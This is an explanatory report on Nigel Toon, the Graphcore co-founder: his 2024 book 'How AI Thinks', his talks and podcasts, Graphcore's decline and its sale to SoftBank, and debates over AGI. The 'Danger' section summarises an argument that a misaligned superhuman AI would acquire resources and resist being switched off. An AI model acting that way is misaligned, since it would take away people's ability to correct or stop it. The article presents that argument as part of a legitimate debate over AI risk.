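# Nigel Toon's 2024 interviews and talks on "How AI Thinks"

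## Nigel Toon, his book and the 2024 publicity tour

Nigel Toon is a British engineer and technology executive who co-founded Graphcore, a Bristol company that designs computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2024 he published *How AI Thinks*, a book for general readers, and he spent much of the year promoting it on the radio, in podcasts and at literary festivals. He argued that AI is a powerful tool that people can keep under control, and that much of the fear around it comes from not understanding how it works. He was also running Graphcore at the time. The company had very few sales, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought it in July.

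### Career

Toon's father was an electronics engineer who had worked on computers in the 1950s, and Toon built a computer from a kit as a teenager. He later spent 13 years at Altera, an American chipmaker, where he set up a European business that grew to more than $400m in annual revenue, according to *Nigel Toon*, a profile published by the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab. He then co-founded Icera, a maker of modem chips for 3G phones that Nvidia bought for $435m in 2011. After that he was chief executive of two more chip companies, Picochip and XMOS. Graphcore began inside XMOS and became a separate company in 2016, though Toon traces the idea to a pub lunch in Bath in January 2012 with his co-founder, Simon Knowles.

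UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state body that funds much British research, listed him as a board member in August 2023. His speaker biography for the 2024 Isle of Wight Literary Festival still described him as one, and said that UKRI directs over £8bn a year.

### The chips and the models

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, has relatively few fast, versatile cores that handle varied instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, but it also suits AI, which needs enormous amounts of multiplication and addition. Both chips keep most of their data in separate memory, and fetching it takes time and energy. Graphcore tried to reduce both with its Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). Toon (2026), in *Graphcore Co-Founder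 and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down*, describes a chip with as much onboard memory as the designers could fit and many cores that pass data directly to one another. The first model, which went to Microsoft in 2018, had more than 1,200 cores.

EPCC (2026), the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, describes a similar layout in a chip from another firm, Tenstorrent, and warns that programmers often have to become experts in each chip of this kind and redesign their code for it. This is a disadvantage for any newcomer whose customers already have software that runs on GPUs. Toon writes that many of the IPU's features have since appeared in the latest GPUs.

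These chips mostly run neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by connection strengths, adds up the results and passes a number on. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the desired one, works out how to adjust each strength to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. The learned numbers are called parameters. A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, usually with further training to answer questions and do tasks; OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on one. Such a model can produce fluent text that is untrue, and a false statement presented as fact is called a hallucination.

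In *How AI Thinks*, Toon (2024) uses parameter counts to compare machines with brains. He gives GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about 175 billion parameters and its successor GPT-4 about 1.7 trillion, against some 100 trillion connections in a human brain. By those figures, the brain has roughly sixty times as many connections as GPT-4 has parameters. This gives some idea of scale but very little of ability. The comparison is also loose, because OpenAI did not publish a size for GPT-4 when it released the model, and a parameter is a single stored number, while a connection between brain cells is a living structure that changes over time.

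### The book

*How AI Thinks* was published on 8 February 2024 by Torva, an imprint of Penguin Random House's Transworld division. It has 320 pages in three parts. Part one is a history of computing and AI, with a chapter on Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In part two, Toon compares human and machine intelligence and discusses consciousness and the "singularity", a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI system keeps reprogramming itself to become more intelligent. Part three covers uses in medicine, education and the environment, then the risks and what to do about them.

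Toon wrote the book because of public fear of AI. Clarke reports in *Graphcore’s CEO Nigel Toon authors AI book, goes on the road* that Toon said on LinkedIn that many people were afraid of AI because they did not understand it, and that most books on the subject required more mathematics and computer science than they knew. The introduction makes the same point: "Our lack of understanding leads us to fear the machine." Toon suggests that part of the unease is the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's term for the discomfort people feel when an artificial figure looks almost human. He recalls that children at early screenings of *Shrek* cried because Princess Fiona looked too lifelike.

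This is a plausible account of why lay people worry, but it does little to explain why specialists who understand the technology worry too. The introduction makes only a passing remark about "supposed experts" with strong opinions. The argument over runaway machines comes later, in the chapters on the singularity.

Toon's account of intelligence starts from data. A photograph on a phone is just a set of dots, he writes, until somebody adds the context that they show a cat. Context turns data into information, and a learner who generalises from several pieces of information has knowledge. Intelligence is using that knowledge, for instance to point out the next cat. Toon holds that animals, plants and even single cells follow this process, and that AI methods now let computers learn from information too. If so, people and machines must differ in something other than the basic process. He opens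 the second chapter with a joke about this, announcing the arrival of 150 million intelligent machines that will one day be in charge, then revealing that he means children. He goes on to say that a baby is born with a great deal of capable "software" from evolution, whereas his home-made computer did nothing until he had programmed it to read its keyboard.

Toon is both impressed by language models and wary of them. He notes that GPT-4 passed the American bar examination, but he calls ChatGPT an overconfident "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings words together without understanding them. He was judging the models of 2022 and 2023, when he wrote the book.

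Toon's most important claim for his later talks is about human control of AI, meaning people's ability to set what a system does and to correct or stop it. Early in the introduction he states as a present fact that AI, like any machine, "is under our control". Near the end he writes that it "can be kept firmly under human control", and he promises to discuss the controls this will require. This second claim depends on people putting those controls in place, so it is more consistent with the risks he lists, including bias, loss of privacy and smart weapons.

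Reviewers liked the book's accessibility. In *How AI Thinks brings AI to the people*, a review for the electronics news site eeNews Europe, Flaherty called it a sensible, easy read for non-specialists. He credited Toon with a simple framework for assessing AI and with disposing of the trolley problem, the puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should hit, which people often raise about self-driving cars. He found the book thin in some areas. It mentions the bias that comes from training data but leaves out key research on it, and its discussion of ethics omits Timnit Gebru and the other researchers whom, in Flaherty's words, Google "fired", as well as where their work was heading. That is a substantial gap in a book with a chapter called "Responsible AI", because their case bears on whether companies can police themselves. Penguin's page for the book quotes Simon Hunt of the *Evening Standard*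 calling it "a fascinating read", though publishers naturally select favourable quotes.

### The tour

Clarke listed nine engagements in advance, from a Times Radio interview two days after publication to a festival in Leeds in October. There is firm evidence that Toon appeared at two of them. Harrogate International Festivals' *Nigel Toon* page has a podcast of his talk, recorded live at an evening called Berwins Salon North, and a news report covers his talk in Guernsey.

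More bookings followed during the year. TechWorks' *Nigel Toon* (2024), a speaker note from a British electronics industry body, lists him as presenting "How AI Thinks" at an AI conference. Borders Book Festival's *Nigel Toon* page advertises a talk in June and is now labelled "Past Event", which confirms only that the date has passed. The magazine Marshwood Vale announced a Dorchester talk alongside its interview with him. 4YFN, the start-up event at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, also has a biography of him on its speaker pages, and Buxton International Festival published a programme note, *How AI thinks*.

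| Date in 2024 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Times Radio interview | Announcement (Clarke) |
| 20 February | Just about Books, Bristol | Announcement |
| 22 February | Harrogate | Took place; podcast recording |
| 27 February | Mobile World Congress, Barcelona | Announcement; speaker biography |
| Speaker note dated 4 March | TechWorks AI conference | Speaker note with the talk's title |
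| May | Guernsey Literary Festival | Took place; news report |
| May | Charleston Festival, Lewes | Announcement |
| 14 June | Borders Book Festival | Programme note, "Past Event" |
| June | Felixstowe Book Festival | Announcement |
| July | Buxton International Festival | Announcement; programme note |
| 15 October | Dorchester Literary Festival | Announcement |
| October | Leeds Festival of Ideas | Announcement |
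| No date given | Isle of Wight Literary Festival | Speaker biography |

Toon also recorded podcasts, sat on panels and gave interviews, including one to the technology news site UKTN. These contain far more of his argument than the festival programmes do. The Buxton note, for example, takes nearly all its wording from the publisher's description on Penguin's *How AI Thinks* page, so it shows how Penguin marketed the book but can't be used as evidence of what Toon told the audience.

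### Graphcore in 2024

Investors had once backed Graphcore as a rival to Nvidia, whose GPUs dominate AI computing. They valued it at $2.8bn in 2020, according to Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024). In 2019 Toon had forecast revenue of $1bn for 2024, but Sifted's *Graphcore cofounder exits company one year on from SoftBank acquisition* (2025) puts revenue for 2023 at $4m. The company reported sales of $2.7m and a pre-tax loss of $205m for 2022, according to Morningstar's *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*, and it closed its branches in Norway, Japan and South Korea. An important deal with Microsoft fell through. Graphcore also withdrew from China, blaming American export controls, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Chinese firms may have made up a significant share of its customers. In late 2023, a few months before the book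 appeared, the company warned of material uncertainty over whether it could continue as a going concern.

In the middle of the tour, SoftBank rescued Graphcore by buying it. Graphcore announced the sale on 11 July 2024, and neither side disclosed the price. AnandTech's *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* (2024) cites reports of $400m and $500m. Toon told journalists that the $500m figure was inaccurate, and Sifted's sources said the price was below the nearly $700m that investors had put in. Toon confirmed that employees with ordinary shares would get nothing, and said he would receive a payout.

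Toon blamed the company's troubles on a lack of "scale and level of investment". Graphcore had reached 500 people and was competing with firms that had tens of thousands on the same work. Former employees told Sifted that the causes were poor commercial and technical decisions and a market that had shifted in a direction that didn't suit the company. Both explanations could be true, and Graphcore had so little revenue that it is hard to tell how much more investment would have helped.

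Toon had a direct financial interest in AI's growth throughout the tour. More AI meant more demand for chips, and until July his company badly needed customers and a buyer. He also stood to gain from anything that weakened Nvidia's hold on the market. Graphcore's backers included Microsoft and, according to Rise of AI's *Dr. Nigel Toon* profile, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, all leading figures in the industry he was explaining to the public.

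Some of Toon's claims suit his business interests, though that does not make them false. These include his reassurance about AI and the book's passage on calls for openly available language models, so that Europe would not depend on a few foreign companies. A British chipmaker could expect to benefit from such a policy. His public doubts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can, fit his interests less well, at least after Graphcore's sale to SoftBank. In the official announcement, *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute*, Toon (2024) welcomed the new owner and quoted a SoftBank executive on the role of new chips in "the AGI journey".

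### Toon and Graphcore since the tour

Knowles left Graphcore in August 2025. That month, Sifted's *Graphcore CEO to launch deeptech VC fund* (2025) reported that Toon, still chief executive, was setting up an investment firm, BlankPage Capital, with the investor Ekaterina Almasque. He later became executive chair and stepped down from that post on 31 July 2026, leaving Marcus McElroy in charge. UKRI's page about him has not changed since August 2023, so it does not show whether he still sits on its board.

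Digital Today, citing CNBC, reported that SoftBank put $457m into Graphcore in April 2026, with more expected that year, and that Graphcore planned to invest up to £1bn in a campus in Bengaluru. Toon wrote on leaving that the company had gone "from strength to strength" and was approaching 1,000 employees. The hiring and investment are signs of SoftBank's commitment, but they do not show whether customers are buying. Harold (2026), in *Europe’s AI chip moment*, an industry analysis from November, treats Graphcore as an incumbent with a second chance and doubts whether technical innovation alone will decide who wins. Graphcore's newer British competitor Fractile raised $720m in one round that month, about as much as Graphcore raised in total while independent. Toon's new firm plans to back semiconductor and AI companies, so he still has a stake in the industry's growth.

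## The Guernsey talk: human and machine intelligence

Toon gave an hour-long lunchtime talk at the Guernsey Literary Festival on Thursday 2 May 2024. The festival listed the talk as sold out. The fullest record is a news story from the next day, Bailiwick Express' *AI is still just in the foothills* (2024). The story is mostly paraphrase with a few quoted phrases, so much of the wording is the reporter's. It also covers remarks on China and the British government's AI unit, which relate to Toon's views on who should control AI.

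Toon reused the book's joke that 150 million "intelligent machines" would arrive that year. "We call them children," he said, to laughter. The number is somewhat high, since the United Nations estimates roughly 130 million births a year. The joke served the talk's main purpose of playing up human intelligence by presenting babies as still the best learning machines anybody produces.

### Data, information and knowledge

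Toon called intelligence a "misunderstood concept", and in his book he gives one reason for the misunderstanding. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he writes, people usually dismissed such feats as tricks or decided that the skill involved was not really intelligence. He wanted a definition that would not change whenever a machine won.

In Guernsey, Toon briefly described the book's steps from data to information, knowledge and intelligence. The number 38.9, for example, is data by itself, but it is information if it is a child's temperature in Celsius this morning. A parent who remembers how several earlier fevers went has knowledge, and uses intelligence to decide whether to ring the doctor. In the book, Toon adds that communication matters at every step, and that memory is itself a "time-shifted form of communication".

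He traced all this technology back to Claude Shannon, who, in the reporter's paraphrase, created binary digits in 1948. But binary numbers are centuries older, and Shannon credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon's achievement was a theory of how to measure information and how much of it a telegraph or telephone line can carry.

His measure depends on how unlikely a message was before it arrived. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Each side of a fair coin has a probability of 1/2, so the result of a toss carries 1 bit. The name of the winner in a race between eight equally matched horses carries 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify it. Rarer events carry more information. By Shannon's figures for English, E makes up about 12% of letters and W about 2%, so an E taken alone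 carries about 3.1 bits and a W about 5.6. Shannon liked the logarithm partly because it makes information add up as one would expect, so that two punched cards hold twice as much as one.

None of this involves meaning, which Shannon called "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, introducing Shannon's theory in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warns that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. A coin toss carries 1 bit whether it decides who washes up or who inherits a house.

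Toon and Shannon use the word "information" differently. For Toon, information is data plus context, while Shannon left context out on purpose. If a program must label a photograph with one of eight equally likely animals, the label "cat" carries 3 bits even if the photograph shows a dog. Shannon's theory explains how to store and send the photograph, but it doesn't support the idea that a machine gains knowledge, in Toon's sense, by processing information.

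Toon overlooks this difference in one of his own examples. He said, again in paraphrase, that machine learning had already revealed that bats have complex language and even names for each other. He may have been thinking of a 2016 study of Egyptian fruit bats by Yosef Prat, Mor Taub and Yossi Yovel. They trained software on about 15,000 calls, and it identified the caller and the kind of situation much more often than chance, and the bat being addressed by a smaller margin. The calls therefore contain information about individuals, but the study did not show that bats have names, which would be particular calls that other bats use to refer to an individual.

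### Brains and parameters

Toon also compared ChatGPT with the brain, which he said has trillions more connections. Nobody has counted the brain's connections, so researchers estimate the number of synapses, the junctions through which brain cells signal to each other. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, gathered published estimates, which range from 30 to 138 billion neurons and from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. Because each synapse joins two neurons, Nowinski multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and halves the result. The textbook figure of 86 billion neurons is itself uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence is consistent with anything from 61 to 99 billion.

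| Basis of the estimate | Synapses | Multiple of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses each | 15 trillion | about 86 |
| 86 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses each | 43 trillion | about 250 |
| Toon's figure in the book | 100 trillion | about 570 |
| 86 billion neurons, 10,000 synapses each | 430 trillion | about 2,500 |
| 138 billion neurons, 30,000 synapses each | 2,070 trillion | about 12,000 |

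"Trillions more" is correct in every row, and would still be correct if GPT-4 has the 1.7 trillion parameters Toon gives it. But the highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest, so the ratio itself means little.

The larger problem with comparing the two numbers is that parameters and synapses are different kinds of things. Toon writes that parameters are "equivalent to" synaptic connections, but a parameter is a single number. Nowinski's fullest description of a synapse uses twelve numbers just to record where it is and what it joins: identifiers for two neurons and two terminals, three coordinates for each terminal, and two radii. It leaves out the synapse's strength and chemistry. Synapses also vary in kind. Unlike synapses, a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends.

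A brain also does much that a chatbot does not. Most of its neurons, about 50 to 70 billion by the more credible counts, are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. It seems odd to count these when comparing the brain with a program that only has to write. Toon makes a better comparison in his book, where he puts the brain's power consumption at about 25 watts. A single high-end AI chip can draw several hundred.

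Parameter count is a poor measure of ability because developers keep finding better ways to train. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence of this in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed far more. Better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Parameter count is an even cruder guide than computation, because it leaves out both the amount of training and the quality of the method.

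### "Predictive text"

The reporter paraphrases Toon as saying that ChatGPT makes mistakes, hallucinates and is fundamentally just a powerful version of predictive text. Shannon made an early form of predictive text by hand. He opened a book at random and copied down a letter, then turned to another page, read on until that letter appeared and copied the one after it, and so on. When he did the same with words, he got a passage that included "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Any few words in a row make sense, but the whole passage is nonsense because each choice depends only on the word before.

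A large language model takes account of far more of the preceding text. It gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training program scores it with Shannon's formula. If the model gave the correct word a probability of 1/8, the penalty is 3 bits, which falls to 1 bit if training raises the probability to 1/2. The average penalty is the pretraining loss, which Kaplan describes as measuring how well a raw model can compress the information in text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposing that companies compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity is another way to express the average loss. A loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely options.

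Toon's phrase accurately describes the first stage of training and helps to explain hallucination. Training penalises the model based on whether it predicted the words, with no separate check on whether they are true, so it can favour a plausible falsehood.

The phrase leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. This stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, which the pretraining loss does not measure. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost identical losses of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them, with a loss of about 0.876, but scored only 137. Radar Digital's *Anthropic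 compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that small gaps are unreliable because the index scores came from differing test settings. The gap between 127 and 149 is not small, though, and three successive Claude Sonnet models show a similar rise, from 130 to 140, with almost no change in loss.

A mathematical result from autumn 2026 about matrix multiplication is even harder to reconcile with the word "just". AI chips such as Graphcore's spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n grids, so doubling the size means eight times the work. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims,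 and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a machine-generated proof in October that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and another in November that nothing lower is possible. With an exponent of 2.25, doubling the size of very large grids means a little under five times the work.

Several mathematicians have since proved the October result in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for other specialists. OpenAI also proved the exponent of 9/4 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version leaves out division, which the written proof allows, so it does not cover the paper's full statement, though the difference matters little for the exponent. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes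 an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed two checking programs. The result will not speed up anyone's computer, since it concerns how the work grows for enormous grids, but a program that repeated what people usually write about this problem would have answered 2 instead of 9/4.

Toon was right, though, that the models make mistakes. OpenAI calls its collection of machine-generated mathematics "raw research data", and in October it withdrew three papers that had not been checked with the proof assistant Lean after someone found a sign error. The models still produce confident errors, and mathematics is unusual in having software that can catch them. Toon's own book gives a reason not to make too much of these errors, since it quotes Alan Turing's remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Calling a chatbot "just" predictive text also looks much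 like dismissing Deep Blue as a trick, which Toon criticises.

### "Still just in the foothills"

This phrase, which the story quotes directly, can mean that AI is not very good yet or that it still has a lot of room to improve. The audience probably heard both meanings, since the story opens with Toon saying that people had initially overestimated the technology.

As a judgement of ability, Toon's view dated quickly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. AI was already near that limit when Toon spoke. Progress in mathematics followed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,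 Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

As a claim about how much climbing remains, "foothills" holds up well. Toon also said that people overestimate technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. This is an old saying, usually credited to the futurist Roy Amara, and it gives Toon some cover, since he did expect AI to surprise people eventually. But it has no dates in it, so almost any outcome would fit. If the long term arrived within about thirty months, Toon was too slow as well. He had less excuse than most, having just told the same audience that chips had gone from four transistors to 100 billion, and that cars improving at that rate would travel at 200 times the speed of light. (The sum works for a car that started at about 5 miles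 an hour.)

Toon takes a similar view in the book. Marshwood Vale's article on it paraphrased him as saying that AI was a long way from replicating the complexities of consciousness and the human brain. That may well still be true, but the mathematics suggests that a machine can do some of the work people do with their brains without being much like a brain.

### Programmers, schools and factories

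Toon expected large changes for software developers. He likened them, in the reporter's words, to intelligent monks writing great scripts, a comparison with the time before printing, when the few people who could write did it for everyone else. Eventually, most people would be able to tell computers to "do your bidding". Much of this has come true. By 2026, people who can't program could describe a simple application in ordinary English and get one that runs. They may not be able to tell whether it is safe or correct, so some developers will still have work. As reported, Toon gave no date and no estimate of how many jobs would go.

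He wanted schools to focus less on reading, writing and arithmetic and more on curiosity, creativity and critical thinking. He also said that arts and humanities students are better at writing prompts than science and engineering students, and that the number of people taking arts and humanities subjects should not fall. The story includes no evidence for the comparison between students. The wider proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the talk. If intelligence comes from knowledge, as Toon argued, pupils need to know a good deal about a subject before they can think critically about it. Someone who reads poorly and can't do a rough sum would also struggle to notice a hallucination.

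Toon compared AI's coming effect on industry to the electrification of factories. This is a good comparison, and it suggests a slow start. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how many factory owners at first simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, once each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the building around the work. AI could follow the same course even if the models improve quickly, because firms would still have to reorganise to benefit.

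"We need to decide who profits from the technology," Toon said, adding that 1% of the world's population holds 25% of its wealth. The real share appears to be much higher, which would have strengthened his point. Estimates from the banks Credit Suisse and UBS put it at around 45% in the early 2020s.

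## Podcasts and panels: the case against pursuing AGI

Six months after Guernsey, on Raffaele Gaito's podcast Growth Talks, Toon discussed what AI developers should be aiming for. The 48-minute episode, "Nigel Toon on How AI Thinks and why AGI is a Bad Idea", came out on 13 November 2024.

Gaito's notes to Growth Talks' *Nigel Toon on How AI Thinks* (2024) are milder than his title, saying that Toon explains why chasing AGI "might be a misguided goal". They don't include Toon's reasons, or any of Gaito's questions or Toon's answers. They are also careless with facts, putting the SoftBank sale at $600m although neither company had disclosed a price. The notes are good evidence that Toon had doubts about AGI as a goal, but they give little indication of how strong those doubts were.

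Someone who calls AGI a bad idea could mean that nobody can build it, that it would be less useful than specialised tools, or that it would be dangerous. These claims need different evidence, and the first is hard to combine with the third, because AGI can't be dangerous if nobody can build it. Gaito's notes don't attribute any of these claims to Toon or record his reasoning on AGI, though his other statements suggest he is more likely to hold some of them than others.

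### Whether AGI is possible

Toon and Knowles (2022) said in *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer* that Graphcore would deliver an "ultra-intelligence AI computer" by 2024, a goal that sounds more ambitious than AGI. They called the machine the Good computer, after the Bletchley Park codebreaker Jack Good.

In 1965 Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This is the "intelligence explosion" behind the singularity that Toon discusses in his book. Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Toon and Knowles credit him with helping to describe its computer, HAL 9000, but don't mention that HAL kills most of the crew.

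The Good computer was to cost about $120m and perform 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second. Its four petabytes of memory would hold models with 500 trillion parameters, about five times the number of connections Toon gives for the brain. According to *Huge foundation models are turbo-charging AI progress*, an article Graphcore reposted, the firm wanted the computer to be Good's machine, or at least a big step towards it. There is no sign that Graphcore ever delivered one.

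Holding a model that size is much easier than training it. Toon later told the optical communications site Gazettabyte that developers must increase a language model's size and its training data equally, according to research. DeepMind published the best-known version of that finding in late March 2022, a few weeks after the Good announcement. It implies roughly 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 500 trillion parameters would therefore need 10 quadrillion tokens and about 3 × 10³¹ operations, which would take around 95,000 years at 10 exaflops. A design that used only 1% of the parameters for each token would still need about 950 years.

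At full speed, the same machine could have done 10²⁶ operations in under four months. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs larger than that to the government. So it might have been a very useful computer, but not because it could hold more parameters than a brain has connections.

Toon may have changed his mind between the announcement and the podcast, or "ultra-intelligence" may have been mostly marketing. Either way, it would be odd if he thought AGI impossible after putting his name to that post. When he told Marshwood Vale that AI was a long way from replicating the brain, he was describing how far AI had to go, not ruling AGI out.

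Other critics do reject the concept itself. *Artificial general intelligence*, an essay from the consulting firm AlixPartners, calls AGI "a category error" and sometimes "a wilful deception". In *AGI*, an episode of his podcast TechFirst, Koetsier discusses a similar question with Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge. Lawrence has compared AGI to an "artificial general vehicle". No vehicle is best for every journey, since a plane is no use for going to the shops, and he thinks intelligence depends on circumstances in the same way. In his book *The Atomic Human*, he points out that people can share only about 2,000 bits a minute by talking, while computers exchange billions, so there is little reason to expect the same sort of mind in both.

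This is a good argument against treating intelligence as a single scale. It is weaker against AGI as developers usually describe it, which only has to match the range of things people can do. People already have that range, so the concept is at least coherent. On a Google DeepMind podcast, the company's co-founder Shane Legg went further and said that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. The physical limits on brains support his claim. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on very little power, and its signals travel at about 120 metres a second at best. A data centre can be as large as its owners can afford, and signals in its optical fibres travel more than a million times faster. These differences show that greater than human ability is possible, but not that any particular company knows how to build a system that has it.

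### General and specialised systems

Lawrence's vehicle example works better as an argument that AGI would be less useful than specialised tools. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist at IBM, makes that case on grounds of cost, telling Rubio-Licht in *AGI might have an efficiency problem* that using AGI for every task might be overkill and that businesses may get more from focused models. A language model needs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it produces, so one with a trillion active parameters does about a hundred times as much arithmetic as one with 10 billion. If both can sort invoices correctly, using the larger one wastes electricity. IBM sells small models to businesses, so Puri also has an interest in making this argument.

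Specialised models, however, often perform worse than general ones. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained largely on financial documents. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Xianzhi Li and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, a general-purpose model, beat it on several tests, including questions about company reports. Small models trained for a single task still did better than GPT-4 on some of the other tests. A small model may well suit a firm with one repetitive job, but a firm with many different jobs would have to build and maintain a model for each.

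Toon's book partly supports the specialised view. Most of the everyday AI he describes with approval is narrow, such as the software that checks his credit card payments when he travels and the driver assistance in his car, although the latter has reported an 80mph limit in a 30mph zone. But he calls these examples "still quite simple, even ChatGPT", and looks forward to a next generation that will change far more.

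In remarks to Gazettabyte after the SoftBank sale, Toon predicted how developers would build more capable systems, and did not say that they should stop at specialised ones. He described a move from one model containing everything to many models, "each of which is an expert in a particular area", with a way of choosing among them. This could also be read as an argument against AGI, but the design, called a mixture of experts, still gives the user a single general system. The experts are usually parts of one large network, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token, so the system needs less computation to run than its size suggests. Each expert's specialty generally emerges during training, and may be punctuation rather than a field such as law. Toon also expected models to become bigger and "much more complex", and said that only "one-dimensional scaling" was over.

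### Danger

The third claim fits Toon's published views least well. He writes in his introduction that AI "is not going to run out of control" and that there are good reasons for optimism about "hypothetical Doomsday scenarios".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the opposite view in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if companies succeed in building AI that is smarter than people at everything, it will kill everyone. Developers train these systems instead of designing their behaviour line by line, so they can't reliably choose what a system ends up pursuing. A system with even slightly wrong aims would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and people could not stop it if it were much more capable than they are. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, treats the truth of that prediction as the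 only question that matters about the book.

In his introduction, Toon describes AI as a tool "following a method imprinted by humans". Engineers do choose the training method, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about the behaviour it produces. Toon's own account of machines that learn from information, instead of following instructions step by step, makes their concern harder to dismiss. But their conclusion also depends on training producing persistent, harmful aims and on people missing them until it is too late, and neither follows simply from the fact that machines learn.

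Someone can believe that people can control AI and also that they should not build AGI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, proposed something like this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and he wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. On this view, part of controlling AI is deciding what not to build. The position would be a natural one for Toon, who often calls AI a tool, but there is no evidence that he took it.

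Aguirre's proposal would limit AGI's autonomy, which is much of what attracts people to it. A feature from Imperial College London attributes AGI's expected impact to the possibility that it could be "left alone to invent and think".

The developers' best reply to the charge that AGI is a misguided goal is that its benefits would be enormous. On the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would help to cure cancer and might help to eradicate tropical diseases. He also said that there were "immense and grave risks", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the world after AGI would be "uncharted territory". Both therefore accept much of the case about danger. Anthropic has argued that if someone is going to build such systems anyway, it is better for cautious companies to lead. That argument is weaker if the cautious companies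 are making everyone else hurry.

Whether the benefits of AGI justify pursuing it depends on how many of them specialised systems could deliver. The best example in favour of specialisation is AlphaFold, a system from Hassabis's company that predicts the shapes of proteins. It earned him and his colleague John Jumper a share of the chemistry Nobel Prize a month before Gaito's episode. But predicting a protein's shape is a well-defined problem with many known answers to learn from. Curing a disease also involves choosing which problem to work on, designing trials and interpreting unexpected results. A general system would have a clearer advantage in those tasks.

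### The other recordings

Growth Talks was the only one of these appearances to advertise AGI as a subject. Toon recorded a podcast with Andrew Gaule in January, before the book came out. In March he spent an hour with Bilal Hafeez, whose firm Macro Hive sells research to investors. Macro Hive's *Nigel Toon on How AI Thinks and How We Can Control It* (2024) takes the last part of its title from the book's subtitle, but the episode notes list chip types, data and information, and neural networks as topics, not control. The comparison of chips included Graphcore's own, which was convenient for Toon because he was its chief executive and the company needed a buyer.

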